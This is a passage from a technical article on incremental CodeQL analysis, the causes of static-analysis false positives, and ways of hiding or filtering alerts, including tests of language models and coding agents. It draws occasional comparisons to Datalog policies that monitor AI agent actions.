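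Updating can be very fast when a deletion has only local effects. FlowLog took about 7 milliseconds to remove one fact from a points-to analysis, compared with the 2.23 seconds Yu and colleagues measured for a full run.

### How much CodeQL could reuse

Szabó first measured how much CodeQL could gain from incremental analysis, without building an incremental engine. He took six popular Ruby projects and the newest 1,000 commits of each, ran a full analysis after every commit, and counted the rows that differed from the previous result. Any incremental engine would have to change at least those rows.

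The analysis was CodeQL's SQL injection query with one modification. The original query stops early when it finds no possible path from a source to a sink, so it would do little work on projects without such vulnerabilities. Szabó made it track data between all function call arguments and all function parameters, so that it did the heavy computation every time.

The results at first looked discouraging. For spree, an online shop platform of 73,000 lines, the database held an average of 2.76 million facts about the code, and the analysis derived 217 million more. Regardless of size, commits changed an average of 4 million stored facts, counting deletions and insertions, while replacing the whole database would have taken about 5.5 million changes. The derived facts underwent 209 million changes per commit.

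The cause was the way CodeQL numbered the parts of a program. The importer that fills the database gave each expression or statement the next number from a counter, so an insertion changed the numbers of everything after it, including later files. Here a developer adds a line at the top of `page.rb` (simplified to one number per statement):

| Statement | Counter, before | Counter, after | Path, before | Path, after |
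| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first line of `page.rb` | 101 | 102 | `page.rb r_1` | `page.rb r_2` |
| second line of `page.rb` | 102 | 103 | `page.rb r_2` | `page.rb r_3` |
| first line of `util.rb` | 103 | 104 | `util.rb r_1` | `util.rb r_1` |

With the counter, every row that mentions the first line of `util.rb` is now different, even though nobody edited that file. Szabó instead built each identifier from the file's path and the element's position in the syntax tree. For example, `r_1_3` is the third child of the first child of the root. The importer then hashed this text to an integer. An insertion can still change the identifiers of elements that follow it in the same file, but it doesn't affect those in other files.

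The structured values that QL rules create had the same problem. Szabó saved the numbers from the analysis of one commit and reused them for the next.

With stable identifiers, the number of changed rows grew with the size of the commit. On spree, commits of up to 1,000 changed lines altered at most about 5% of the derived facts, and results on the other projects were similar. Most of the facts could therefore be reused, although 5% of 217 million rows is still about 11 million.

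Java was harder because CodeQL also takes facts from the project's build, and Szabó would have had to change the Java compiler to use the same identifiers. Instead, he kept identifiers stable only in files that a commit did not change. The number of changed rows again grew with the size of the commit.

### The iQL prototype

Szabó then built iQL, which runs CodeQL queries on an existing incremental engine, Viatra Queries. This engine splits rules into small steps, such as joins and filters, and stores the result of each in memory. When a fact changes, each step computes how its result changes and passes only the difference to the next. The stored results make updates fast but take up a lot of memory.

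iQL takes the rules after CodeQL's compiler has optimised them and translates them for Viatra Queries. Some CodeQL operations, such as finding shortest paths, had no incremental version. For these, iQL runs the original code on the full input, compares the output with the previous one and passes on the difference.

Szabó also built a hybrid version to save memory, in which the ordinary CodeQL engine evaluates the non-recursive rules and Viatra Queries handles only the recursive ones. If one table feeds only a second, and the second feeds only a third, CodeQL computes all three together and Viatra Queries stores just the last. A table that feeds two others ends such a chain, so both can use its stored copy.

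He tested both versions on 200 commits from each of two small projects, pagy (6,000 lines) and errbit (9,000 lines). Before and after each update, an automatic check compared every table with the result of ordinary CodeQL and allowed differences only in the identifiers.

| | Fully incremental | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First run, pagy | 66 min, 71 GB | 14 min, 22 GB |
| First run, errbit | 67 min, 73 GB | 15 min, 23 GB |
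| Update, commits up to 1,000 lines | about 15 s at most | under 1 min |

These update times leave out the work of extracting facts from the code, because Szabó computed the differences between databases in advance.

Ordinary CodeQL needed only about a minute to run the same analysis from scratch on these projects, so the hybrid saved little or no time per commit. The fully incremental version was at least four times as fast, but if each update takes 15 seconds instead of a minute, the time saved makes up for the long first run only after about 90 commits. Szabó suggests preparing the main branch in advance and starting each pull request from there, which is why he considers the first run acceptable. He sees memory as the main obstacle, since GitHub's standard machines had 7 GB.

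The first run took almost the same time on both projects because most of that time went into setting up the network of steps. The comparison with a full scan might therefore look better on a larger project, but Szabó tested only small ones because of the memory use.

### Alerts only in changed lines

GitHub began with a simpler method, which it calls diff-informed analysis. It still builds a database of the whole codebase but looks only for alerts in the lines that a pull request adds or modifies. According to GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI*, the scan passes those lines to the queries as a table:

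```
restrictAlertsTo("src/utils.ts", 16, 17).
restrictAlertsTo("src/utils.ts", 27, 27).
```

Queries can use this table to skip work, but they don't have to, so a filter afterwards removes remaining alerts outside the changed lines. The filter keeps an alert if any of its locations, including related ones, falls within those lines.

In May 2025, GitHub introduced incremental CodeQL analysis for JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Ruby and Python. GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* reports tests on more than 8,000 repositories, in which some scans became 58% faster. GitHub added the other languages in September, and its *Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages* reports performance gains in query evaluation of roughly 5% for C# and C/C++ and 20% for Go.

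The alerts that developers saw on a pull request did not change, because GitHub had already hidden the irrelevant ones. But the filter can miss a vulnerability caused by deleting code. If a pull request only deletes the line `d = escape(d)` before `writePage(d)`, it creates a vulnerability but adds no line, so the pull request shows no alert. The scan of the main branch after the merge should find it, because GitHub doesn't use the filter there. For a pull request that only deletes lines, GitHub tells users to put a dummy row in the table, because an empty table would turn the restriction off and produce every alert in the codebase.

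### A small database laid over a cached one

Overlay analysis also avoids rebuilding the whole database. After each merge, a scan of the main branch builds a full database and stores it with many intermediate results and Git's identifier for the content of each file. When a pull request arrives, a new scan compares the stored identifiers with the current ones, extracts facts only from the files that differ, and lays the small new database over the stored one.

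To reuse results correctly, CodeQL has to know which ones depend only on a single version of the code. GitHub's *Annotations* explains that library authors mark predicates as local or global. The engine evaluates a local predicate separately on the old and the new database, and a global predicate on both combined. The compiler rejects a local predicate that depends on a global one. In Datalog, the taint example might look like this:

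```
Dep(x, y)  :- OldDep(x, y), InFile(x, f), !Changed(f).
Dep(x, y)  :- NewDep(x, y).

Tainted(x) :- Source(x).
Tainted(x) :- Dep(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

`OldDep` and `NewDep` are local and hold the dependencies inside functions. If a pull request changes 3 of 2,000 files, the engine computes `NewDep` from those three, ignores the `OldDep` rows for those files, and reuses the rest. `Tainted` is global because taint can cross files, so the engine recomputes it for the whole codebase.

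GitHub calls the first step discarding, and it can need more care than this. GitHub's *Module Overlay* shows that the Java library discards most elements of a re-extracted file but keeps those that other code can refer to, unless they no longer exist in the new version.

In March 2026, GitHub switched overlay analysis on for five of the languages or language pairs below, based on results from more than 100,000 repositories. C/C++ and Go followed in June, when GitHub reported on another 15,000. The averages cover seven days and group the repositories by how long a full scan takes:

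| Language | Under 3 min | 3 to 7 min | Over 7 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 29% | 47% | 70% |
| Python | 11% | 57% | 70% |
| Ruby | 10% | 43% | 63% |
| Java | 22% | 32% | 51% |
| C/C++ | 17% | 34% | 46% |
| Go | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| C# | 4% | 6% | 8% |

If these percentages mean time saved, a ten-minute Python scan now takes about three minutes. Slow scans speed up the most in every language, and developers are most likely to stop waiting for those. GitHub did not explain why C# scans speed up so little.

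On GitHub's website, the speedup applies only to repositories that use the default set of queries and whose code CodeQL can extract without running the project's build. A scan also needs a stored database from the same version of CodeQL, so after each upgrade, roughly every two weeks, scans have to run in full until the main branch has a new database.

The iQL prototype updated recursive results directly, so its update time grew with the size of the commit. GitHub's overlay analysis instead recomputes every global predicate, so the time for part of each scan still grows with the size of the codebase. But it needs neither DRed nor a huge network of stored steps in memory. It can delete all of a file's stale rows at once, and unchanged files keep their identifiers because the scan doesn't extract them again.

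Overlay analysis also moves work to library authors. iQL translated most rules automatically, while CodeQL's developers had to divide their predicates into local and global ones. The results may also be less exact. Szabó required identical tables, but GitHub's guide says a fresher stored database gives more accurate results, which implies that a scan using an old one can differ from a full scan.

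### Agent runs only grow

The record of an agent run gains events but never loses any, so a monitor avoids the deletions that are hardest for incremental engines. This is partly why Palumbo and colleagues list incremental evaluation as a future extension of FORGE. But a late approval can still lift a denial, because the approval rule uses negation. A late `Barrier` row would be worse, because it would remove the taint from one event and possibly from everything that depends on it, so the engine would have to delete results again. A monitor can avoid both problems by recording whether an event is a barrier when it records the event, and by recomputing denials for each proposed action. Pinheiro (2026), in *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt*, gave language models a Datalog session that keeps its results up to date while they answer questions about a body of data. A change to the data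 took about 1 millisecond, but the session's rules can't contain negation, so it could not run the approval rule.

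## Why correct queries raise false alarms

A query can run on a correct engine, pass all its tests and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) read 500 of CodeQL's false alerts about Java programs to find out why. Usually the query had matched the pattern its author intended and reported a real data flow, but it lacked information about the project, such as who may call a function or which values the function accepts.

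### How the study chose its alerts

The programs came from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of Java projects with publicly recorded vulnerabilities, which Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) started in *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*. For each vulnerability, it includes the code before the fix and the locations the fix changed. Sajadi and colleagues ran a suite of 124 security queries on 167 vulnerable versions from 110 projects. They counted an alert as true if one of its paths ran through a method involved in the known vulnerability, and as false otherwise. Then they picked the ten queries with the most false alerts.

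Those ten queries produced 19,456 false alerts, 11,613 of them from the log injection query, which looks for outside text that reaches a log file. Sajadi and colleagues sampled 50 random results from each query and read the surrounding code. They noted who could control the value, whether it reached the sink, what checks it passed on the way and whether the code ran in production. They left out any case that looked like a real vulnerability.

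The sample contains 50 results from each query, so the shares of the causes apply only to the sample, not to the alerts a developer would see. The two logging queries produced three quarters of the false alerts but only a fifth of the sample. The most common cause in both was a mistake about who can control or read the data, so this cause is probably more common among all the alerts than in the sample.

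### Five kinds of missing knowledge

The largest group, with 183 alerts (36.6%), consists of cases where the query missed a check or limit that makes the flow safe. One is in Apache Jena, a database for linked data. CodeQL reported that a name from a web request decides which folder the program deletes. Simplified, the code is:

```
name = nameFromRequest(request);
if (!registry.contains(name)) stop("unknown dataset");
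path = databaseRoot.resolve(name);
if (exists(path) && !isSymbolicLink(path)) deleteAll(path);
```

A visitor can only name a dataset that the program has already registered, so the request can't delete an arbitrary folder. Someone who knows Jena could probably express the registry check as one of CodeQL's barrier guard rows. Other cases in this group have no similar check that a row could describe. For example, one query looks for requests that control whether a security check happens, and in 48 of its 50 sampled alerts the request only affected which part of the program handled the request.

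In 147 alerts (29.4%), the code runs where no attacker can reach it. Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, includes a tool for evaluating its own parsers. The tool builds database commands by joining pieces of text, which is what the SQL query looks for. But it reads that text from log files that a developer passes on the command line, and writes to an evaluation database.

Another 138 alerts (27.6%) involve a trust boundary that the query doesn't represent. In Apache Kylin, a data analysis platform, a value from a web request becomes part of a file name:

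```
@RequiresAdministrator
void updateLogin(project, request) {
    target = new File(configFolder, request.principal() + suffix);
    copy(uploadedFile, target);
}
```

CodeQL followed the value correctly from the request to the file operation. Sajadi and colleagues labeled the alert false because only administrators can run the method. The permission check also admits administrators of a single project, so the label is right only if they too should be allowed to choose file names on the server. A company that rents out projects to its customers might not want to allow that.

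In the remaining two groups, the analysis or its model of the code was wrong. In 25 alerts (5%), all from the query for locks that a program may fail to release, CodeQL misjudged the cleanup code. In one from Apache RocketMQ, a messaging system, the method takes the lock inside a `try` block and releases it in the matching `finally` block, which Java runs even after an error. CodeQL still found a path on which the lock seemed never to be released. In the other seven alerts (1.4%), the sink was harmless. For instance, CodeQL reported cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as a script in other people's browsers, at a line in Apache NiFi that only copies bytes between the program's own components.

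The first three groups make up 468 of the 500 alerts. A more precise points-to analysis would remove few of them, because the reported flows exist. Similarly, an agent policy that blocks file operations whose path comes from outside would also block an administrator's request, unless someone records who the administrators are.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reaches a different result for 704 false CodeQL alerts. It attributes 35.8% of them to analysis that lost track of data between functions or files, and 20.2% to paths that the program can never take because of its branch conditions. But 627 of the alerts concern C and C++ code, and nearly all of those are about missing null checks or memory leaks. Queries for these problems depend on how the program uses memory, regardless of who controls the data. The classification also has no category for test code or trusted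 users, so any alerts with those causes would have been counted in other categories. The main cause of false alarms therefore seems to depend on the kind of query, and anyone running a policy with several kinds of rules should probably keep separate statistics for each kind.

CodeQL's queries for missing null checks raised 6,345 alerts in gpac, a multimedia program. Of these, 4,827 arose because callers skipped the check, relying on a project convention that certain functions never return null.

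### Rules fitted to the alerts someone has read

A developer can dismiss a false alert, or a filter can remove it after the analysis, but the query stays the same. Sajadi and colleagues instead changed the queries, so that they leave out results that fit a known harmless pattern. In Datalog, two of these refinements look roughly like this:

```
Report(x) :- Alert(x), !Harmless(x).

// A finally block around the lock releases it again.
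Harmless(x) :- Acquire(x, lock), Release(u, lock),
               InFinally(u, f), Covers(f, x).

// The code is in a method that reviewers found to be privileged.
Harmless(x) :- InMethod(x, "OAuthProviderProcessingFilter",
                           "validateSignature").
```

The rule about locks describes a common way of writing Java and can apply to any project. The rule about privileged code names one method in one class, so it can't detect an authorisation check anywhere else and would stop working if a developer renamed the method.

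The refinements removed 409 of the 500 reviewed alerts (81.8%) and 3,158 of the roughly 20,000 results from the ten queries (15.8%). The reviewers wrote the refinements to remove those 500 alerts, so the 81.8% mainly shows that CodeQL can express the reasons they found. The 15.8% is a better guide to how the refinements perform on code that nobody has reviewed for this purpose.

The drop differs a lot between refinements. The paper compares each one with the reviewed alerts that had the matching cause, but for the full set it uses all the results of the queries concerned. To make the columns comparable, this table divides by all results of those queries in both cases:

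| Refinement leaves out results where | Queries covered | Removed, reviewed alerts | Removed, full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a `finally` block releases the lock | 1 | 40% | 49% |
| the request only selects a route through the program | 1 | 64% | 54% |
| a number can't leave its safe range | 1 | 64% | 25% |
| the code is a test, example or demo | 10 | 17% | 8% |
| the code only runs during installation or migration | 1 | 20% | 5% |
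| only a privileged user can act | 8 | 28% | 3% |
| the program validates the value | 5 | 24% | 2% |
| the value comes from a trusted part of the program | 8 | 16% | 1% |
| few people can read the log | 2 | 19% | 0.6% |

The refinements in the first two rows rely on the structure of the code, and they work about as well on the full set as on the reviewed alerts. Those in the last four rely heavily on lists of methods that the reviewers had looked at, and they remove almost no other alerts. Part of the drop for refinements that cover several queries may come from the many logging alerts in the full set. That can't explain the drop from 20% to 5% for installation code, because that refinement covers only one query.

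The full set comes from the same 110 projects as the reviewed alerts. In an unreviewed project, a list of named methods would usually match nothing, so the refinements would probably remove even less than 15.8%.

Some knowledge applies to many projects without being a general rule of the language. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which filters alerts after the analysis, reports 865 CodeQL alerts on the same benchmark and judges 95.66% of them false. Automatic escaping of text by a web framework explained over 30% of the cross-site scripting alerts, across more than 15 projects. A fact like this belongs in a shared library, while the gpac convention is of no use to other projects and belongs in gpac's own table. If a policy puts both kinds of exception in the same rules, it will be hard to tell which exceptions are safe to reuse.

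Overly broad exceptions to a rule can hide real bugs. Without the condition `Covers(f, x)`, which the paper's simplified listing leaves out, the lock rule would accept a `finally` block anywhere that releases the same lock, so one correctly written method could hide a missing release in all the others.

### What the refinements lost

The refined queries kept 49 of the original queries' 56 true results. The refinement for test and example code and the overlapping refinements for trusted and validated values removed the other seven. The number of false results for each true one fell from about 357 to about 344. A developer who read every result would have less to read but would find real problems at only a slightly higher rate.

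The 56 results are paths and locations that belong to seven vulnerabilities, and five of those vulnerabilities account for 53 of the results. Losing seven results could therefore remove one or more vulnerabilities from the reports, or none.

For most of the queries, the benchmark also can't measure how many real errors the refinements hide. Of its 81 vulnerabilities of the kinds that the ten queries look for, 76 concern file paths or cross-site scripting. Six queries have no matching vulnerability, including the three covered by the first three rows of the table. If the refinement for locks hid a real error, the count of true positives would stay the same.

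The rule for labelling results adds further uncertainty. Each version of a project has one recorded vulnerability, and any result that doesn't pass through the methods involved in it counts as false. A result that finds an unknown vulnerability therefore counts as a false alarm, and a refinement that hides it looks like an improvement. The reviewers guarded against this by reading the code for the sampled results, but nobody did so for the other 19,000 or so. The rule can also count a false alarm as true, because a path may run through a vulnerable method for an unrelated reason.

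Maintainers of an agent policy would have the same difficulty if they knew about only a few past incidents. They could count the denials a new exception removes, but they would need recorded runs with known harmful actions of each type to find out what it lets through.

### Fewer alerts and missed vulnerabilities

CodeQL's ten queries found only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities. They found 5 of the 52 involving file paths, 2 of the 24 involving cross-site scripting, and none of the other five. A refinement can't raise these numbers because it only removes results. An empty report would have no false positives, so the number of alerts alone is a poor measure of quality.

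Other tests on overlapping data also found low detection rates, though higher than this one. Li and colleagues ran CodeQL's queries for four kinds of vulnerability on the benchmark's original 120 cases and detected 27. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, CodeQL detected 22 of 155 Java vulnerabilities. The studies used different queries and cases, so the figures don't show a trend over time.

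Missing project knowledge also causes many of these misses. In the project-scale study, CodeQL found only 3 of 50 memory leaks in C and C++ programs with its standard settings. It found 28 when the researchers gave it a list of the functions each project uses to reserve and release memory. A list of the functions that clean or check data could similarly reduce false alarms. Recording facts about a project can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms, while adding exceptions can reduce only false alarms.

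Adding sources and sinks usually adds false alerts. Li and colleagues built IRIS, in which a language model reads the functions that a project calls and labels them as sources or sinks for CodeQL. With GPT-4, IRIS detected 69 of the 120 vulnerabilities. But even after the model had discarded most of the paths, IRIS reported an average of 179 per project on a sample of 40 projects, compared with 26 for CodeQL alone.

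### Agents that adapt the refinements

If a refinement only works in the project it was written for, each project needs its own, and writing CodeQL takes skill. Sajadi and colleagues tested whether coding agents could write these refinements. They took 50 false positives from outside the reviewed sample, five for each query. An agent received the alert, the project's source code and the query, and had to change the query so that it no longer produced the alert. The agent was not allowed to simply match the file path, line number or project name.

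Each agent did every task twice, once with the study's refinement for that query and cause as a template and once without it. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running a Claude Opus model. This table shows the results out of 50 tasks:

| | Codex, no template | Codex, template | Claude Code, no template | Claude Code, template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
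| The new query compiled | 15 | 45 | 18 | 46 |
| It also removed the alert | 14 (28%) | 28 (56%) | 14 (28%) | 31 (62%) |

The template seems to have helped mainly with the query language. About two thirds of the queries written without it did not compile, but 28 of the 33 that did compile removed the alert. Nearly all the queries written with the template compiled, though about a third of those failed to remove the alert. Log injection was the hardest case. All ten queries written from a template compiled, but only two worked, perhaps because whether a logging alert is false tends to depend on who can read the log. Newer models that are better at writing CodeQL might need the templates less, but they would still need project details such as who can read the log.

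Success in this test meant only that the query compiled and the alert was gone. The study's design included a check of whether the new queries also removed known true positives, but the results have no figures for it. An agent could therefore have succeeded with an exception that was much too broad.

*QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test for agents that write new queries from descriptions of known vulnerabilities. A query had to report a path through the code that the fix later changed when run on the vulnerable version, and no such path when run on the fixed version, so the test rejected queries that reported too much as well as those that reported too little. Claude Code met this standard for 10% of 176 vulnerabilities on its own, and for 53.4% when it had a tool that checks CodeQL syntax, a searchable database of documentation and example queries, and feedback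 from running each attempt.

### Testing a change on near-identical cases

Agents can also damage a query by trying to fix a fault it doesn't have. In *ARQ*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) had agents improve twelve of CodeQL's official queries for C and C++. For each suspected fault, an agent wrote two nearly identical small programs, one that the query judged correctly and one that it misjudged. The agent then ran both with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that detects memory errors while a program runs, to establish which had the error.

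One query looked for programs that free the same memory twice, but it only reported two calls if they were in the same branch of the code. It therefore missed this case:

```
if (a) free(p);
if (b) free(p);      // frees p again if a and b are both true
```

The agent confirmed the error by running the program, then relaxed the condition. It could keep the change only if the new query also gave the right answer on every earlier test program. The two programs in each pair share the same names and differ only in the behaviour that matters, which discourages agents from matching the name of a function in one example.

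To see how much the test runs mattered, the researchers took away the agents' ability to run the query or the programs. The original queries found 5,110 errors in Juliet, a standard collection of test programs. Queries produced by agents using GPT-5.4 found 4,946 with the test runs and only 546 without them. In some transcripts, the agent wrongly decided that a cautious query was raising false alarms and added conditions that removed only real errors.

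The original queries raised no false alarms on Juliet. In the project-scale study of real C and C++ projects, about 86% of the CodeQL alerts that the researchers checked were false. The two results come from different queries and code, but small test programs probably contain few of the conventions and trusted users that cause false alarms in practice. Similarly, a policy that makes no mistakes on short, invented agent runs could still block a lot of legitimate work.

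*Beyond Compilation Feedback* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "over-pruning" for the loss of a real finding during a repair. Its system, SemWeaver, improves checkers that a language model has written from Linux kernel bug fixes, mostly for another tool, the Clang Static Analyzer. SemWeaver accepts a change if the checker newly detects the bug or raises fewer alerts on the fixed code, but never if the checker loses a warning it already gave on the vulnerable code. It also gives its agent the analyser's information about the code, such as the orders in which its steps can run. Of 39 checkers, 23 gave a warning on the vulnerable version after SemWeaver's repairs, compared with 15 after the original system's own repair process.

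One of these checkers concerned a loop that reads items `i` and `i + 1` of a list with N items. The loop ran up to the last item, so its final step read past the end, and the fix made it stop one step earlier. The first checker raised an alert on both versions of the loop because it only looked for a protective `if` around the access. SemWeaver's checker compares the largest position the loop can read with the length of the list, which determines whether the access is safe.

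Yi and colleagues then wrote 114 variants of the program with different names, list lengths and ways of writing the loop. The new checker was right on all 114, while the checker from the original repair process was right on 56. This kind of test would also suit an exception in an agent policy. If a maintainer allows a blocked email because its recipient is a known customer, the test set should include the same email sent through a tool with a different name, which the policy should still allow, and an email to a stranger, which it should still block.

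## Choosing which alerts people see

To rewrite a query, a team needs tests that resemble real code and someone who knows CodeQL. A team without these can leave the queries as they are and control which alerts people see, by switching off whole queries, hiding particular alerts, or having a language model sort through the alerts. Each method shortens the list but may also remove real problems.

### Precision grades and query suites

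A CodeQL query that raises alerts can have a precision grade of low, medium, high or very-high. According to GitHub's *Query file metadata and alert message style guide*, the grade indicates only "broadly" what share of the query's alerts are real problems, and it also reflects the alerts' context and relevance. A query also has a severity (error, warning or recommendation), and security queries have a severity score from 0 to 10. Precision and severity together determine how GitHub displays the results, according to its *Metadata for CodeQL queries*.

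The grades also decide which queries run. Tweag (2025) shows part of a selection file that GitHub ships with CodeQL. Leaving out its exceptions, it amounts to two Datalog rules:

```
Selected(q) :- RaisesAlerts(q), Tag(q, "security"), Precision(q, "high").
Selected(q) :- RaisesAlerts(q), Tag(q, "security"), Precision(q, "very-high").
```

GitHub's *CodeQL query suites* describes two built-in suites. The default suite contains highly precise queries that return few false positives. The security-extended suite adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity, and may return more false positives. By GitHub's count in July 2026, 131 of the 628 security queries did not run by default. A team that keeps the default suite won't see problems that only those 131 queries would find.

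GitHub's staff, rather than the contributor, add the precision grade and severity after testing a query. The style guide gives no percentages for the four grades and doesn't describe the code used for testing, so an outsider who wants to check a grade has to run the query and read the results.

A query also gets the same grade for every project, although false alarms depend heavily on the project. A query for missing null checks would deserve a low grade on gpac, where callers rely on a convention about null values, even if it is precise elsewhere. Changes to shared libraries can also alter a query's precision, and the grade will then be out of date until somebody tests the query again.

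### Alerts that nobody acts on

Google judged its checks by what developers did with the alerts. Its Tricorder platform shows the results of many analysers as comments during code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any report that the user chooses not to act on. A correct report therefore counts as false if the developer didn't understand it and moved on. The definition excludes incorrect reports that lead developers to make the change anyway. Google's example is a Java check that flags calls to `contains` on a hash table. That method searches the table's values, although many callers want to search its keys. Even a developer who did mean the values can make the code clearer by calling `containsValue` instead.

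Each Tricorder comment had buttons, and the team calculated a rate for every analyser from the clicks:

```
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
```

An analyser that reached 10% went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, the team could switch the analyser off immediately, but usually worked with its author first. Before launch, a new analyser also had to pass a test in which the team ran it on existing code and checked a sample of the results by hand.

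On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, and developers clicked "Please fix" 716 times and "Not useful" 48 times. Most findings never appeared in a review because they were on unchanged lines. About 6% of the clicks were "Not useful", but that rate doesn't measure effective false positives as Google defined them. Google's definition includes every comment that people saw and ignored, which Tricorder couldn't record. Leaving out ignored comments makes the rate too low, while another omission raises it, because many authors fixed a problem before a reviewer could click "Please fix". Sadowski and colleagues treat the clicks as a signal of annoyance.

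The rate was still useful for noticing when an analyser broke. For one analyser, which checks Java documentation comments, the rate had fallen below 10% when the developer introduced a bug in week 24 of 2014. "Not useful" clicks rose sharply, the developer traced the cause from the click logs and bug reports, and the fix came out in week 33.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) says the 10% limit was at first "somewhat arbitrary". Sadowski and colleagues note that it matches the cutoff of other systems, including Coverity, a commercial bug finder. Coverity's developers described their experience of selling the tool in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010). A 2019 blog post about that article, with the same title, reports that developers using Coverity marked errors they didn't understand as false, even real ones. Coverity avoided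 very sophisticated analyses because the errors they find are hard to explain.

Google had a check for calls to a Java function that resembles `printf` but accepts only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, somebody complained that the check had miscounted the placeholders. The check was right every time, because they had used other placeholders. The team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped. A policy that blocks an agent's action needs an equally clear message, or people will report correct denials as mistakes.

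Google allows fewer false positives where an alert interrupts people more. A check that stops code from compiling must have no effective false positives, while one that comments in code review may have up to 10%. Analysers with higher rates can still show results in the code search tool, where specialised teams sort through them. An agent policy could use similar levels, with only its most reliable rules blocking actions.

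Unlike CodeQL, Tricorder has no severity ratings. After Google removed them, developers could no longer filter out low-priority results, and they began to report broken analysers instead. One such report showed that a style checker for C++ was also checking Objective-C files. Until then, the Objective-C developers had hidden all its results.

By January 2018, developers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. Other companies use the fix rate, the share of alerts that lead to a code change within the same review. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, describes the fix rate as effective for finding bad rules. But a low fix rate doesn't show whether the alerts are false or just hard to act on.

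More recent figures from Tencent show that a company can work with far more false alarms if it requires people to read them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's analyser scans every code change in one advertising division. A developer has to read each alarm, which takes about ten minutes, and a second person checks every alarm the developer calls false. More than 90% of the alarms are false because the company prefers false alarms to missed bugs. The 10% limit seems to apply to tools that people are free to ignore.

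### Hiding individual alerts

Four other controls act on single alerts. A developer can dismiss an alert in the tool, which then keeps it closed in later scans. An inline suppression is a comment in the code that tells the tool to ignore a rule on that line. A baseline is a list of the alerts that existed on a certain date, so that people see only newer ones. A filter for changed lines shows only alerts in code that the developer has just edited. Together they amount to one rule, applied after the analysis:

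```
Show(a) :- Alert(a, rule, line), Changed(line),
           !Dismissed(a), !Suppressed(rule, line), !Baseline(a).
```

All four can hide the same vulnerability. In the false alert from Apache Jena, a registry check limits which folders a visitor can make the program delete. If a developer later removed that check, the line that deletes the folder would stay the same, so the tool might match the alert to one that somebody has dismissed or to one in the baseline. A suppression comment would still be next to the line. The filter for changed lines would hide the alert in the pull request because the developer added no lines.

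If the team had instead described the registry check to CodeQL as a barrier guard, the alert would have disappeared only while the check existed. The next full scan after the developer deleted the check would have reported the problem.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that 50.8% of suppressions no longer suppress any warning because the code has changed. A leftover suppression comment can still hide a future vulnerability on the same line. A tool could report comments that match no alert so that developers can delete them, but this would not catch the Jena case, where the comment still matches an alert.

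The argument for baselines is that old alerts are less likely to be worth fixing. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a tool for Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%. In a later survey, developers said that 74% of the issues that stopped their code from compiling were real problems, compared with only 21% of the same kinds of issues in code already in use. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the gap to testing and review, which have usually caught the serious errors by then. This explanation applies less to vulnerabilities, because tests rarely imitate an attacker and a security hole may cause no visible trouble for years.

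A baseline also depends on the tool recognising an alert after the code around it has moved. When Google tried to show only new FindBugs warnings, it sometimes labelled old ones as new. Google later avoided the need for a baseline for checks that stop compilation. It runs a new check over the whole codebase, sends out automatic fixes for every existing case, and switches the check on once the code is clean. Of the surveyed developers who received such a fix, 2% responded negatively. The method works only if a program can write the fixes, so it would not suit most security alerts.

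Tricorder shows most results only on changed lines, but it shows some types, such as unused-variable warnings, everywhere. If a developer deletes the only code that uses a variable, the warning belongs to an unchanged line. A similar exception for CodeQL would have to cover any alert whose path used to pass through a deleted check, and those alerts are harder to identify.

It also matters who can hide alerts. When Google let developers customise FindBugs results individually, members of the same team saw different warnings, and some stopped using the tool after colleagues kept adding code that it flagged. Tricorder therefore allows results to be customised for a project but not for an individual.

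### Language models as filters

A language model can read the code around each alert and judge whether the alert is false. Three recent studies tested this on alerts already known to be true or false, and their results differ widely.

Du and colleagues compared techniques for identifying false alarms, using 433 alarms about C and C++ code at Tencent, 328 of them false. The alarms concerned null pointers, division by zero and access beyond the end of an array. The best technique was LLM4PFA, which uses static analysis to collect the conditions along the reported path and a language model to work out whether they can all be true at once.

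Xiong and Zhang tested coding agents on three sets of alerts. The first came from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. The other two were samples of 50 CodeQL alerts each, one from real Java projects and one from five C and C++ projects. The C and C++ sample was chosen so that the fixes were newer than the model's training data.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, gave ten models CodeQL alerts with the reported data path, the code along it and a list of 10 to 20 rules for the type of weakness. Their real-world set contains 58 alerts from seven Java projects. This table shows some of the best and worst results:

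| Study and alerts | Model | False alerts removed | Real alerts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Claude Opus 4 | 94% | about 13 of 105 |
| Same | GPT-4o | 98% | about 26 of 105 |
| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 94% | 314 of 1,411 |
| Same, Java projects | GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Same, Java projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
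| Same, C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
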